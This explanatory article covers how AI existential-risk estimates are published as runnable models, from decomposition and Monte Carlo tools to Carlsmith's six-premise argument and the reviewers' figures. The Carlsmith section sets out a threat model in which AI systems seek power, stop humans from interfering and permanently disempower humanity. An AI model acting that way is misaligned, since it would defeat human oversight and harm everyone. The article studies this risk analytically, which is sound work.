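# Publishing AI risk estimates as models that readers can run and change

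## What it means to publish a risk estimate as a model

People who work on artificial intelligence often give a probability that it will end in catastrophe. Most state only the number. A smaller group also publishes the calculation behind it, as a spreadsheet, diagram, script or web page, so that readers can enter their own assumptions and see the result. A calculation published this way is a runnable model. The catastrophe is usually an existential one, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, though definitions vary. The informal name for the number is p(doom), short for "probability of doom", whether or not it comes with a model.

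### The numbers on their own

Two estimates from people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, circulated widely in 2026. At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said that he hated the term and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), backed a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in protest. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger said that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

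Hubinger's estimate specifies an event, the death of everyone, and a period of ten years. But it gives only a minimum probability, so 11% and 60% would both satisfy it. Amodei's estimate has no period, and "really, really badly" could cover extinction, a dictatorship or a very destructive war. Others have since filled in these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades and links to the Axios story. That story doesn't mention decades, and its reference to destroying humanity is Axios' explanation of p(doom), not part of Amodei's answer. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attached the same 25% to job losses and security risks. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026) also changed Hubinger's minimum to "somewhere around a 10% chance".

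An estimate's time period gets lost even more easily than the event it describes. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20%, and The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* gives the period as 30 years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets his range beside Hubinger's figure but leaves out the 30 years, which makes the two men appear to agree. If the risk were the same in every decade, Hinton's range would come to roughly 3.5 to 7% per decade, so the low end of Hubinger's estimate is above the high end of Hinton's.

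A careful definition fixes only part of this. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates a 6% chance that, by the end of 2050, an event will kill at least 10% of the world's population with AI as the proximate cause. The event and date are clear, but the figure is the median of forecasts by four AI models, so it has no individual steps for a reader to dispute.

A reader of Hubinger's post would most want to see the steps behind his estimate. As GDN Online noted, he considered the risk from existing models low and worried about systems that improve themselves, but he did not spell out how AI would wipe people out. He may think that such systems are nearly certain to arrive within ten years but fairly unlikely to kill everyone, or that they are fairly unlikely to arrive by then but nearly certain to kill everyone if they do. The editors of Axios called warnings of this sort "impossible to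 validate or appraise", and the economist Tim Harford, writing in the *Financial Times*, wondered whether trading such numbers is a way of avoiding the serious conversation.

### Inputs, structure and output

A model consists of inputs, a structure and an output. The inputs are the numbers that the author or the reader supplies. The structure is the choice of which quantities to include and how to combine them. The output is the result of the calculation.

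Suppose an author wants the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2050, and splits the question into two premises (all the numbers are invented):

1. By 2050 somebody builds an AI system capable of overpowering humanity: 0.5.
2. Given that somebody builds such a system, it causes an existential catastrophe by 2050: 0.2.

The output is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%. Splitting a question this way is called decomposition. The second number is a conditional probability, which means it assumes the first premise is true. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the bar means "given". Readers can easily forget this condition. If a reader enters 0.05 for the second premise because she doubts that anyone will build the system, she counts her doubt twice, since the first premise already covers it.

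A reader who thinks the second premise's value is too low can change it to 0.4, and the output rises to 0.20. If she instead raises only the first premise's value to 0.9, the output is 0.18.

The decomposition also shows where authors disagree even when their totals match. A second author might give the premises probabilities of 0.125 and 0.8, which also multiply to 10%. If both authors then learn that a company has built the system in question, the first premise becomes 1, and the first author's estimate rises to 20% while the second's rises to 80%.

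Amodei has himself moved towards this way of talking. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for a percentage in September 2026, he said that he "used to talk" in unconditional probabilities and now found it more illuminating to ask how they decompose, according to the transcript in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*. He said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10% on the wrong ones. These are conditional probabilities, but he didn't give a figure for each, so we can't tell how much the choice of path, which he wants people to concentrate on, would change the risk. If the two kinds of path are equally likely, an average risk of 10% could come from risks of 2% and 18% or from risks of 9% and 11%. Making sure of the right path would remove four-fifths of the danger in the first case but only a tenth in the second.

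So far every input has been a point estimate, a single number for an uncertain quantity. An author who is unsure can instead supply a distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. For example, the first premise might lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and the second anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35, with every value in each range equally likely. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the two, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of outputs. If the two draws are independent, the average output here is still 10%, but about 22% of the runs come out below 5% and about 7% above 20%.

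Sensitivity analysis measures how far the output moves when one input changes. With the second premise fixed at 0.2, moving the first across its range takes the output from 4% to 16%. With the first fixed at 0.5, moving the second across its range takes it from 2.5% to 17.5%. The second premise has slightly more influence on the output, so someone with a month for research might start there.

### Degrees of openness

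Authors differ in how much of this they let readers see and touch. It helps to separate four cases:

- A stated number, such as Hubinger's or Amodei's. Readers can believe it or not.
- A number with written reasons. Readers can argue with the reasons, but if one of them turns out to be wrong, they cannot tell how far the number ought to move.
- A calculation that readers can follow, with the premises, their values and the arithmetic in print. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which multiplies six premises, is the best-known example.
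- A calculation that readers can run and alter, which is to say a runnable model.

The last two differ little when the arithmetic is short, because anyone can rerun a product of two or six numbers by hand. But when a model draws ten thousand samples from a dozen distributions, readers can't check the result from a printed description and need the file. A calculation can also be runnable but hard to read, such as a web page that has sliders but hides its formulas.

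Much writing on AI risk gives reasons in prose but no explicit model. One modeller who came to the subject from health economics complained that forecasters tend to be cagey about the structure of their models, describing something as "roughly" their model and leaving the impression that the real one is too complicated to fit in a post. Readers can't criticise that structure if the forecaster hasn't written it down.

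### Why authors publish something that runs

The reason authors give most often for publishing a model is that it shows where people disagree. If two people's totals differ by a factor of ten, they can compare the probabilities they gave each premise and find the source of the difference. A team that built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in 2023 remarked that two experts on AI risk may give 15% and 80% for the same premise, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain. The team hoped that a shared model would get people to discuss particular assumptions instead of dividing into camps of "doomers" and "accelerationists".

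That hope has limits, as a forecasting study on AI risk by the same team shows. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) agreed on many quantitative questions about future AI, but they still disagreed about the risk after discussing their differences. The disagreement seemed to come from a general distrust of long, abstract arguments. That distrust isn't tied to any one premise, so comparing inputs won't reveal it unless the author builds it into the model's structure.

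Publishing a model also exposes mistakes, including unclear wording. At a workshop on the team's model, several participants concluded that a premise about the difficulty of alignment combined two questions: how hard it is to build an aligned system, and how likely people are to build a misaligned one. Someone who has to enter a number for the premise is more likely to notice this ambiguity than someone who reads the premise in an essay.

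Publishing a model also makes updates easier to follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25% in June 2025. He said 25% that September, and a year later he told CNN that the chance was "not all that high". Outsiders can't tell whether his view changed or only his phrasing. An author with a published model can change one input when news arrives, and readers can see which one.

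Finally, people can run a model even if they disagree with its published numbers. The 2023 team let visitors enter their own values, choose which experts' values to use, and decide how much weight to give the whole step-by-step argument relative to more general considerations. Users still have to accept the way the model divides up the question, which some of the experts whom Carlsmith's funder approached were reluctant to do.

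### Tyler Cowen's complaint

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen objected that after some twenty years of serious discussion of AI risk, "there isn't a single model done". He said he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world was supposed to end. In response, somebody opened a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether Cowen would agree by 15 October 2023 that such a model existed.

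Carlsmith's six premises had by then been public for two years, so the dispute was over what counts as a model. A member of the interactive team argued that a chain of causal steps, each conditional on the one before, does count. He said that technical steps, such as when a given capability arrives, can have their own technical models. For political steps, he thought it sensible to consult experts or run war games, as people do to estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan. He pointed out that people accept that models of nuclear weapons exist, even though no equation predicts whether a government will decide to build them.

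Another commenter thought this missed what an economist would ask for. He read Cowen as wanting a model specifying the incentives of the actors (AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves), which could be used to work out whether the catastrophe would follow. He said economists distinguish models from survey results.

The second reply seems to describe the gap correctly. In the two-premise example, nothing explains why the second premise has a probability of 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities shows what a set of judgements implies, but the judgements come from outside the calculation. This is useful for finding out where people differ, but it does not give Cowen the mechanism he asked for, and a long chain of premises with a distribution on each is no closer to being one.

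### The oil platforms of Santa Barbara

The 2023 team cited Rigs-to-Reefs, a project on what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California, as evidence that models can settle a bitter argument. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. According to the team, a model helped turn the discussion towards specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved came to support the same plan, and the state legislature passed it into law almost unanimously as bill AB 2503.

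One member of the team works for the company that makes Analytica, the software in which they built their AI model, so the story deserves a check. AB 2503 did become law in 2010, as the California Marine Resources Legacy Act. But the law does less than "the plan became law" suggests. It lets a platform's owner apply to leave part of the structure in the sea, and the state decides case by case. The vote does not show how much the model influenced it, and both the count of 20 out of 22 and the credit given to the model come from the modellers' side.

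Even if the story is right in every detail, it applies only partly to AI. Engineers can estimate the cost of removing a platform, and biologists can count the fish around it, but there is nothing comparable to count when estimating the probability that a system nobody has built would overpower humanity.

### Catastrophe models and arrival models

Models of when powerful AI will arrive, known as timelines models, instead output a date or a distribution over dates. That output can be used in an estimate of catastrophe risk. For example, if a timelines model puts half of its probability before 2050, that supplies the 0.5 in the first premise above.

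Arrival models are also easier to check than catastrophe models. An arrival model usually extends a measured trend in what AI systems can do, and new measurements keep coming in, so errors in its forecast can start to show within a year or two. The final output of a catastrophe model can't be checked this way. Forecasters normally define an event, set a deadline and wait, which Harford called "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans.

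Using one kind of model as an input to the other takes some care. Arrival models define "powerful AI" differently. A system that can pass a long and hostile Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, may or may not be able to plan and carry out a seizure of power, so a date for passing the test is not a date for having that ability. The premises are also linked. If the system arrives in 2030 instead of 2045, researchers have fifteen fewer years to learn how to make it safe, so a reader who moves the arrival date earlier should probably also raise the probability of the second premise by hand, since a model that simply multiplies the two probabilities won't adjust it.

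## Formats and platforms, and what each lets a reader change

A model that multiplies two premises will run in almost any software, but the software determines what readers can do with it. Some formats let them add a premise or rewrite a formula, while others only let them move a slider. Their changes may also disappear when they close the page.

| Format | Can a reader see the formulas? | What can a reader change? | How does a reader keep a changed version? | Cost to the reader |
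|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Yes, one cell at a time | Everything, in a copy | Save the copy | Free in Google Sheets |
| Guesstimate | Yes, one cell at a time | Everything | Copy the model first | Free for public models |
| Squiggle | Yes, as text | Everything | Copy the code | Free |
| Analytica | Yes, one node at a time | Inputs on the web, structure in the desktop program | Save a desktop file | Free up to 100 objects |
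| Notebook or code repository | Yes, as text | Everything | Copy the repository | Usually free |
| Page built for one model | Depends on the author | Usually only the inputs | Share the address, if it stores the inputs | Usually free |

### Spreadsheets

Most readers already know spreadsheets such as Microsoft Excel or Google Sheets. Each cell holds a number or a formula, and clicking the cell shows which. One public Google Sheet collects published estimates of extinction risk and converts them to a common period of 100 years. An annual risk of 0.35% becomes 29.57%, and a reader can confirm that this is 1 − 0.9965¹⁰⁰. The row for a 1993 paper by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott has a question mark where the formula needs a number, so two of its cells show errors.

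An ordinary cell holds a single number, so an author has to do some extra work to enter uncertainty. Take the earlier two-premise model, with ranges of 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.05 to 0.35. As spreadsheet cells it looks like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System built by 2050 | Catastrophe if built | Catastrophe by 2050 |
| 2 | `=0.2+0.6*RAND()` | `=0.05+0.3*RAND()` | `=A2*B2` |

`RAND()` produces a random number between 0 and 1, so row 2 is one run of the simulation. The author copies it down to row 5001 to get 5,000 runs. Then `=AVERAGE(C2:C5001)` gives the average risk, about 0.10, and `=COUNTIF(C2:C5001,"<0.05")/5000` gives the share of runs in which the risk is below 5%, about 0.22. The reader sees 15,000 random numbers, all of which change whenever anyone edits a cell.

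Add-ons can hide this clutter. Oracle sells one for Excel called Crystal Ball. For Google Sheets, Veenie Aerospace's *Ultra-fast Monte Carlo sims in Google Sheets* advertises 100,000 runs in under four seconds. An add-on saves the author work, but readers who want to repeat the simulation need the add-on too.

### Guesstimate and Squiggle

Guesstimate is a web spreadsheet with the simulation built in. Ozzie Gooen made it and later founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the non-profit that now runs it. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) explained the need for it by describing the common mistake of multiplying all the worst cases together and then all the best cases. In the two-premise model, this would give a range from 1% to 28%, but the ends of that range require both premises to be at their extremes at once, which is unlikely. In the simulation,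 90% of the results fall between about 2.6% and 21%.

A Guesstimate author types a range into a cell and picks a distribution, such as uniform or lognormal. According to Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program draws 5,000 samples for each uncertain cell and multiplies them pair by pair, as the spreadsheet above does row by row. But the reader sees three boxes, each with a small chart, and arrows from the two premises to the result. Readers can edit anybody's public model, but the site doesn't save their edits, so readers who want to cite their version have to copy the model first. Private models are available only on a paid plan.

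In a comment on the launch post for *Guesstimate*, an early user shared a model of how much one additional AI safety researcher reduces the risk of extinction, and invited others to change the numbers and note their own estimates.

Guesstimate works well for small models and can break down on larger ones. QURI therefore developed Squiggle, a programming language for the same kind of estimate. The two-premise model takes four lines:

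```
systemBuilt = uniform(0.2, 0.8)
catastropheIfBuilt = uniform(0.05, 0.35)
catastrophe = systemBuilt * catastropheIfBuilt
catastrophe
```

The first two lines define the ranges, the third multiplies them and the fourth makes the answer the main result. According to *Dist*, a page of Squiggle's documentation, the language stores a distribution as a set of samples unless the author chooses another form, so the third line multiplies sample by sample, as the spreadsheet does. The code names each quantity in words, so a reader can see the whole structure at a glance without working out what `A2` refers to. But people who don't write code may be put off by it and find a spreadsheet easier to use.

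Squiggle also has a shorthand, `0.2 to 0.8`, which means that the author is 90% confident that the value lies between the two numbers, so some draws fall outside that range. When both numbers are positive, Squiggle fits a lognormal distribution, which puts most of its weight on lower values and has a long upper tail. With `to` in both lines, the average output drops from 10% to 6.9%. About 1.5% of the draws for the first premise come out above 1, which is impossible for a probability. An author can avoid that with a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

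QURI provides two places to run the language. The playground is a web page that stores the code in its own address, so a reader can share a model by sending the link. Squiggle Hub, which Gooen developed with the programmer Slava Matyuhin, is a free site for saving and publishing models. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes a layout with code on the left and charts on the right, where the charts change as the reader types. The default is 1,000 samples, so the 22% share of runs below 5% would typically be off by about a percentage point. Readers can raise the number of samples in the settings. Every model was public at first, but QURI later added private ones.

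The developers also planned to let one model import another. A catastrophe model could then take its AI arrival date from someone else's timelines model and update whenever that model was revised. This is convenient, but it also means a published risk estimate could change without its own author editing it.

Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub still run in late 2026. In June, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) that he was leaving for Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time employees. The tools will get security updates but no major changes, and QURI has enough committed funding to maintain them for at least four years.

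### Analytica

Analytica is a commercial program from Lumina. An author builds a model by drawing an influence diagram, in which the nodes are quantities and the arrows show which quantity affects which. A node can contain another diagram, so a large model can open with a simple overview.

Analytica is best known in this field for its use by the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which built the 2023 interactive version of Carlsmith's argument. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study on Analytica's own site, describes an earlier stage of the project, when seven researchers diagrammed the arguments without numbers. They coloured debated propositions blue, research agendas green and catastrophic scenarios red. The 2023 model added probabilities and distributions, and readers could run it in a browser.

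Readers can set a slider for each premise. They can also use a menu to replace each single number with a distribution that reflects how far experts disagree, and the program carries this uncertainty through to the result. Readers can click on a node to see its definition. A dashed arrow marks a consideration that the author thinks should influence the reader's judgement but that the calculation doesn't use. An ordinary spreadsheet has no standard way to show this.

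Changing the structure is harder. The desktop program requires Windows, and the free edition lets a user create at most 100 variables or other objects. The 2023 model has about 150, so someone with the free edition can open it, inspect it and change its inputs, but needs a paid edition to add a premise. The file is of little use without Analytica, and the browser version depends on Lumina's servers.

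### Notebooks and code repositories

A notebook, such as one made with the free software Jupyter, combines text, code and charts in one document. A repository, usually on GitHub, stores code files and a record of every change. Readers can see and change everything in both. Each saved change in a repository also has its own identifier, so readers can cite an exact version. This makes a repository the best format for checking later what an author claimed on a given date.

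Authors usually work in the programming language Python and enter uncertainty through a library. *Announcing Squigglepy, a Python package for Squiggle* introduced one that imitates Squiggle's functions. It can also average several forecasters' probabilities by the geometric mean of odds and run Bayesian networks, in which each variable depends only on those pointing to it. Squigglepy was made outside QURI, and its author supports it together with the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The author warned at the launch that later versions might change. Such changes are a problem for old models, because code that runs today can fail in three years if a library it depends on has changed.

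Estimators may not need their own programming language. *Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) presented a new tool built on Squiggle, and a commenter, Roman Leventov, argued that Python notebooks could be made just as interactive and would handle more complex statistics. He suggested Marimo, a newer kind of notebook. Gooen replied that relying on promising new projects is risky, and gave examples of ones that had faded after QURI took an interest in them. Seventeen months later, QURI stopped developing Squiggle, its own language. Python has far more users, so a model written in it depends less on one small team's funding.

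### Pages built for one model

Some authors build a web page for a single argument instead of using general tools. Readers get sliders and a picture and don't need to learn any software. They usually can't change the model's structure unless the author also publishes the code.

Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, made a page of this kind with Shiny, a toolkit for turning statistical code into web applications. It shows Carlsmith's premises as a Sankey diagram, a chart of splitting bands whose widths show their shares of the total. With the probabilities from Carlsmith's 2021 report, the first split removes 35% of the original width, representing futures in which nobody can build the relevant kind of system by 2070. The next two remove another 13% and 31%, and the band for existential catastrophe is about 5% of the original width. The diagram makes it clear that the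 probabilities are conditional, because the 40% for the third premise visibly applies only to the remaining half or so of the band. But it is poor for comparing small risks, because bands of 1% and 2% look much alike.

*AI Probability Trees* did something similar for the same argument with a web tool called Estimaker. Its author also described what the world might look like at the end of each branch. For example, where huge damage doesn't lead to a permanent loss of human control, he suggested that the crisis might make people take the danger seriously in time. A reader who finds one of these worlds hard to imagine has reason to reconsider the probability that leads to it.

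Map of AI Futures is broader. It is a flowchart of questions about how AI might develop, with branches that end in good, ambiguous or existentially bad outcomes. The reader sets a conditional probability for each question, and the page immediately recalculates the chance of reaching every node. Clicking on a node restarts the calculation from there, so the reader can see how likely each later outcome would be if events reached that point.

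The page stores the reader's probabilities in its URL, so readers can share their version by copying the link, without an account. One such URL contains 21 numbers separated by the letter *i*. The numbers have no labels, so an old link could assign them to the wrong questions if the author changed the order. The URL also includes the page's version number, which prevents this as long as the old version stays online.

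One user's result shows how much the structure matters in a tool like this. The available options gave him an 8.9% chance of extinction, close to his own estimate of 10%. But they gave him only a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, while his own estimate was an 88% chance of utopia. The remaining outcomes were ambiguous. He thought the map might be missing a few key paths, or might frame the paths differently from how he would.

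The map's code is public, so readers can build a different version by editing the flowchart's text in one file. Its author, who made it as a personal project, also planned to let users compare their answers with someone else's or add them to a collective forecast, but ran out of time. The AI Futures Model, a simulator of when powerful AI will arrive, lets readers adjust it with sliders on a web page.

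### Models that language models write and check

Gooen built Squiggle AI because even subject experts often struggled with the programming and made mistakes in their models. The user asks a question in ordinary English, and a language model, at first Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes Squiggle code to answer it. The system runs the code and sends any errors back for correction until the code works. If the user wants, it then looks for suspicious results and writes documentation. In January 2025 a full run cost between 10 and 35 cents, took up to three minutes and typically produced 100 to 200 lines of code. After QURI switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gooen said a run could produce around 500 lines.

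With the tool, the time Gooen needed to build a model fell from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes. There was no formal test of quality, partly because most of the questions people ask it have no known answer. Gooen warned that the ranges were often far too narrow, that the models often missed important considerations, and that different runs on the same question often reached very different results. He recommended generating two to four models for each question. One of his examples gave a 24% chance of a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence within a decade. A reader should want to see several more runs before giving that number any weight.

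Gooen's next tool, introduced in *Announcing RoastMyPost* (2025), is a site where language models check blog posts for errors. It can also do a basic review of a Squiggle model. According to the announcement's table of limitations, the fact checker often makes mistakes because it sees too little context. One commenter on the announcement tried the site on his own post and reported that it found two real problems. It also kept objecting that the introduction made unjustified leaps, presumably because it hadn't read the second half, where the justifications were. This was a single informal trial on prose, so it is weak evidence of how well the site would review a risk model.

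A more systematic test concerns single estimates. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a web page of test results from May 2026, gives a recent language model a set of Fermi problems (questions that call for a rough calculation from a few assumptions) and compares each answer with a reference answer. The score is

max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(estimate ÷ reference)|).

An exact answer scores 1, an answer ten times too high or too low scores 0.67, and one off by a factor of a thousand or more scores 0. This is reasonable for counting the piano tuners in a city, but in AI risk, the difference between 1% and 10% is much of what people argue about, and an error of that size loses only a third of the mark. The formula also scores only the final number, not whether the structure behind it makes sense or whether the ranges honestly reflect the uncertainty.

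### How many readers use the controls

AI risk modelers don't seem to have published how many visitors moved a slider, changed a formula or revised their opinion afterwards. The closest figure is Gooen's report that 30 people outside his team ran Squiggle AI 168 times in the months before January 2025. But they were writing new models rather than testing someone else's, and most of the example questions he lists weren't about AI risk. Around 20 people also attended his workshops and strongly preferred the tool to writing code by hand.

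Guesstimate names its most popular model, which estimates how long it takes to get ready for preschool. The other evidence of how people use these models is comments from individual readers, such as a user of Map of AI Futures. Only engaged readers write comments, so their comments aren't evidence of what an ordinary visitor does.

### What goes wrong in practice

Online models can go offline. QURI's forecasting sites Foretold and Metaforecast had stopped working some time before Gooen announced that he would formally close them. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub have four years of funding, which lasts until mid-2030, but many forecasts in this field run to 2050 or 2070. Pages made by one person are even more likely to stop working, and a Shiny application also needs a running server. An author can guard against much of this by putting the formulas and input values in the written report and a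 copy of the code in a public archive.

A saved file can also become useless if readers can't get the software it requires. Analytica models require Analytica, and some spreadsheets require an add-on. Squiggle is also a small language, but it is open source and its files are plain text, so a programmer could translate the four lines above into Python in a minute or two even if every QURI site were gone.

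Google Sheets shows a spreadsheet's version history only to people who can edit it. If an author quietly lowers a premise from 0.4 to 0.3, a reader with viewing rights sees the new result but cannot look up the old one. Someone who quoted the earlier figure then appears to have made it up. A repository avoids this problem if people cite a specific version instead of just linking to the front page.

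The last problem gets worse as models become more detailed. A reader can form an opinion about two premises, and with some effort about six. The shared link to Map of AI Futures contains 21 numbers, which would allow more than ten billion combinations even with only three settings each. Readers who have no view on an input will probably leave it at the author's value, so a page with many sliders can give them an estimate that feels like their own but depends mostly on the author's inputs. An author can reduce this effect by running a sensitivity analysis first and putting the three or four inputs that most affect the result at the top.

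## Carlsmith's six premises and the people who re-estimated them

Noetel's diagram, *AI Probability Trees* and the 2023 Analytica model all use the calculation from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that Joe Carlsmith made public in April 2021. He worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems outside human control will permanently take power from humanity, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. He excluded catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

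When Carlsmith announced the report in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he called the views in it "rough, unstable" and his own, not Open Philanthropy's. In 2025, he recalled that his team there had wanted such reports to let a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the funder's staff follow their view of AI, and then either accept it or tell them where they were going wrong.

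### What the premises say

The report concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The three properties are:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using models of the world.
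- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

The worry is that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If humans would object to the system's goal, it also has a reason to stop them from interfering.

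Carlsmith split the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The short names in the table come from the reviewers' survey.

| Premise | By 2070 ... | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
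| 4. High-impact failures | some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Short versions of the premises, including these, leave out details that affect the estimates. At least one critic has summarised the incentives premise as an 80% chance that anybody would even try to build agentic AI. In the report, the remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, so people use collections of specialised systems instead. Carlsmith also defines "incentives" more broadly than the word suggests. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives,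 by his definition, to make flammable tables.

The alignment premise compares two difficulties, though readers often shorten it to "alignment is hard". It concerns how much harder it is to build a system that won't seek power in the circumstances it would actually meet once deployed than to build one that merely looks good enough to release. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but he found this narrower comparison much harder to judge, which is why he gave the premise 40%.

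Carlsmith chose 65% for high-impact failures because he thought that, if the first three premises held, some companies would probably release risky systems and pressure others to follow. But he also expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings, and he thought companies and governments would try hard to avoid losses in the trillions. He thought the situation would look dire by the time disempowerment was in question, but that people might still get it under control. He said he hadn't thought very much about the last premise.

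### How firmly Carlsmith held the 5%

Carlsmith warned readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". The total ranged from about 1% when he gave every premise a low value to about 40% when he gave every premise a high one. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He regarded 5% as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, since one could happen without all six premises being true, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

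As a check, he reworked the argument with three premises, giving a 65% chance that APS systems are feasible, a 35% chance that alignment is difficult in the sense above, and a 20% chance that the misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%. As he acknowledged, this is weak confirmation because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

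### The move to above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives no reason and no new values for the premises. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and that there would be strong incentives to build them, the product would be only 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Faster progress in AI therefore can't explain the whole rise unless he also raised a later premise or added something for scenarios that the premises don't cover.

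Carlsmith came closest to explaining the change in a 2023 essay, where he wrote that he had come to give less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical of catastrophe than his explicit reasoning. For example, he had expected language models to improve quickly, yet trying the newest ones still surprised some part of him, and he concluded that his gut feeling hadn't reflected information he already had. The essay doesn't connect this to the May 2022 note, so it may explain only part of the change or none of it.

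Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to join Anthropic. According to his Forethought profile, he works there on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. When he announced the move, he said he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the median person at the company. That comparison doesn't show which of his six probabilities he would now change.

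### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities for the premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and later added two more reviews. Four of the named reviewers are academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who studies AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public, which is unfortunate given Cowen's complaint that the field lacked the kind of model an economist would recognise.

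The table gives their answers in per cent, ordered by total. The totals are the reviewers' own and don't always equal the product of the premise probabilities.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95, given timelines only | 95 for the rest together | – | – | >77 |
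| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
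| Computer scientist | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The totals differ by a factor of more than three million. Each total is the product of the probabilities given to the six premises, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, and the spread in the logarithmic totals can be divided among the premises. Among the nine reviewers who answered all six, alignment difficulty accounts for a little under half of the spread and disempowerment for a little over a third. Most of that comes from Thorstad, whose answers to those two premises are hundreds of times lower than some of the others'. Without him, alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for about a quarter each, timelines for a fifth and high-impact failures for a sixth. Incentives account for about 2%.

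The reviewers may have agreed on incentives partly because the draft they were reviewing contained Carlsmith's numbers, and people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. Four reviewers gave exactly his 80%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner repeated three of his numbers in a row. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah avoided this problem because, according to the Alignment Newsletter, he filled in his own values before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had been too low on high-impact failures and moved to about 4%.

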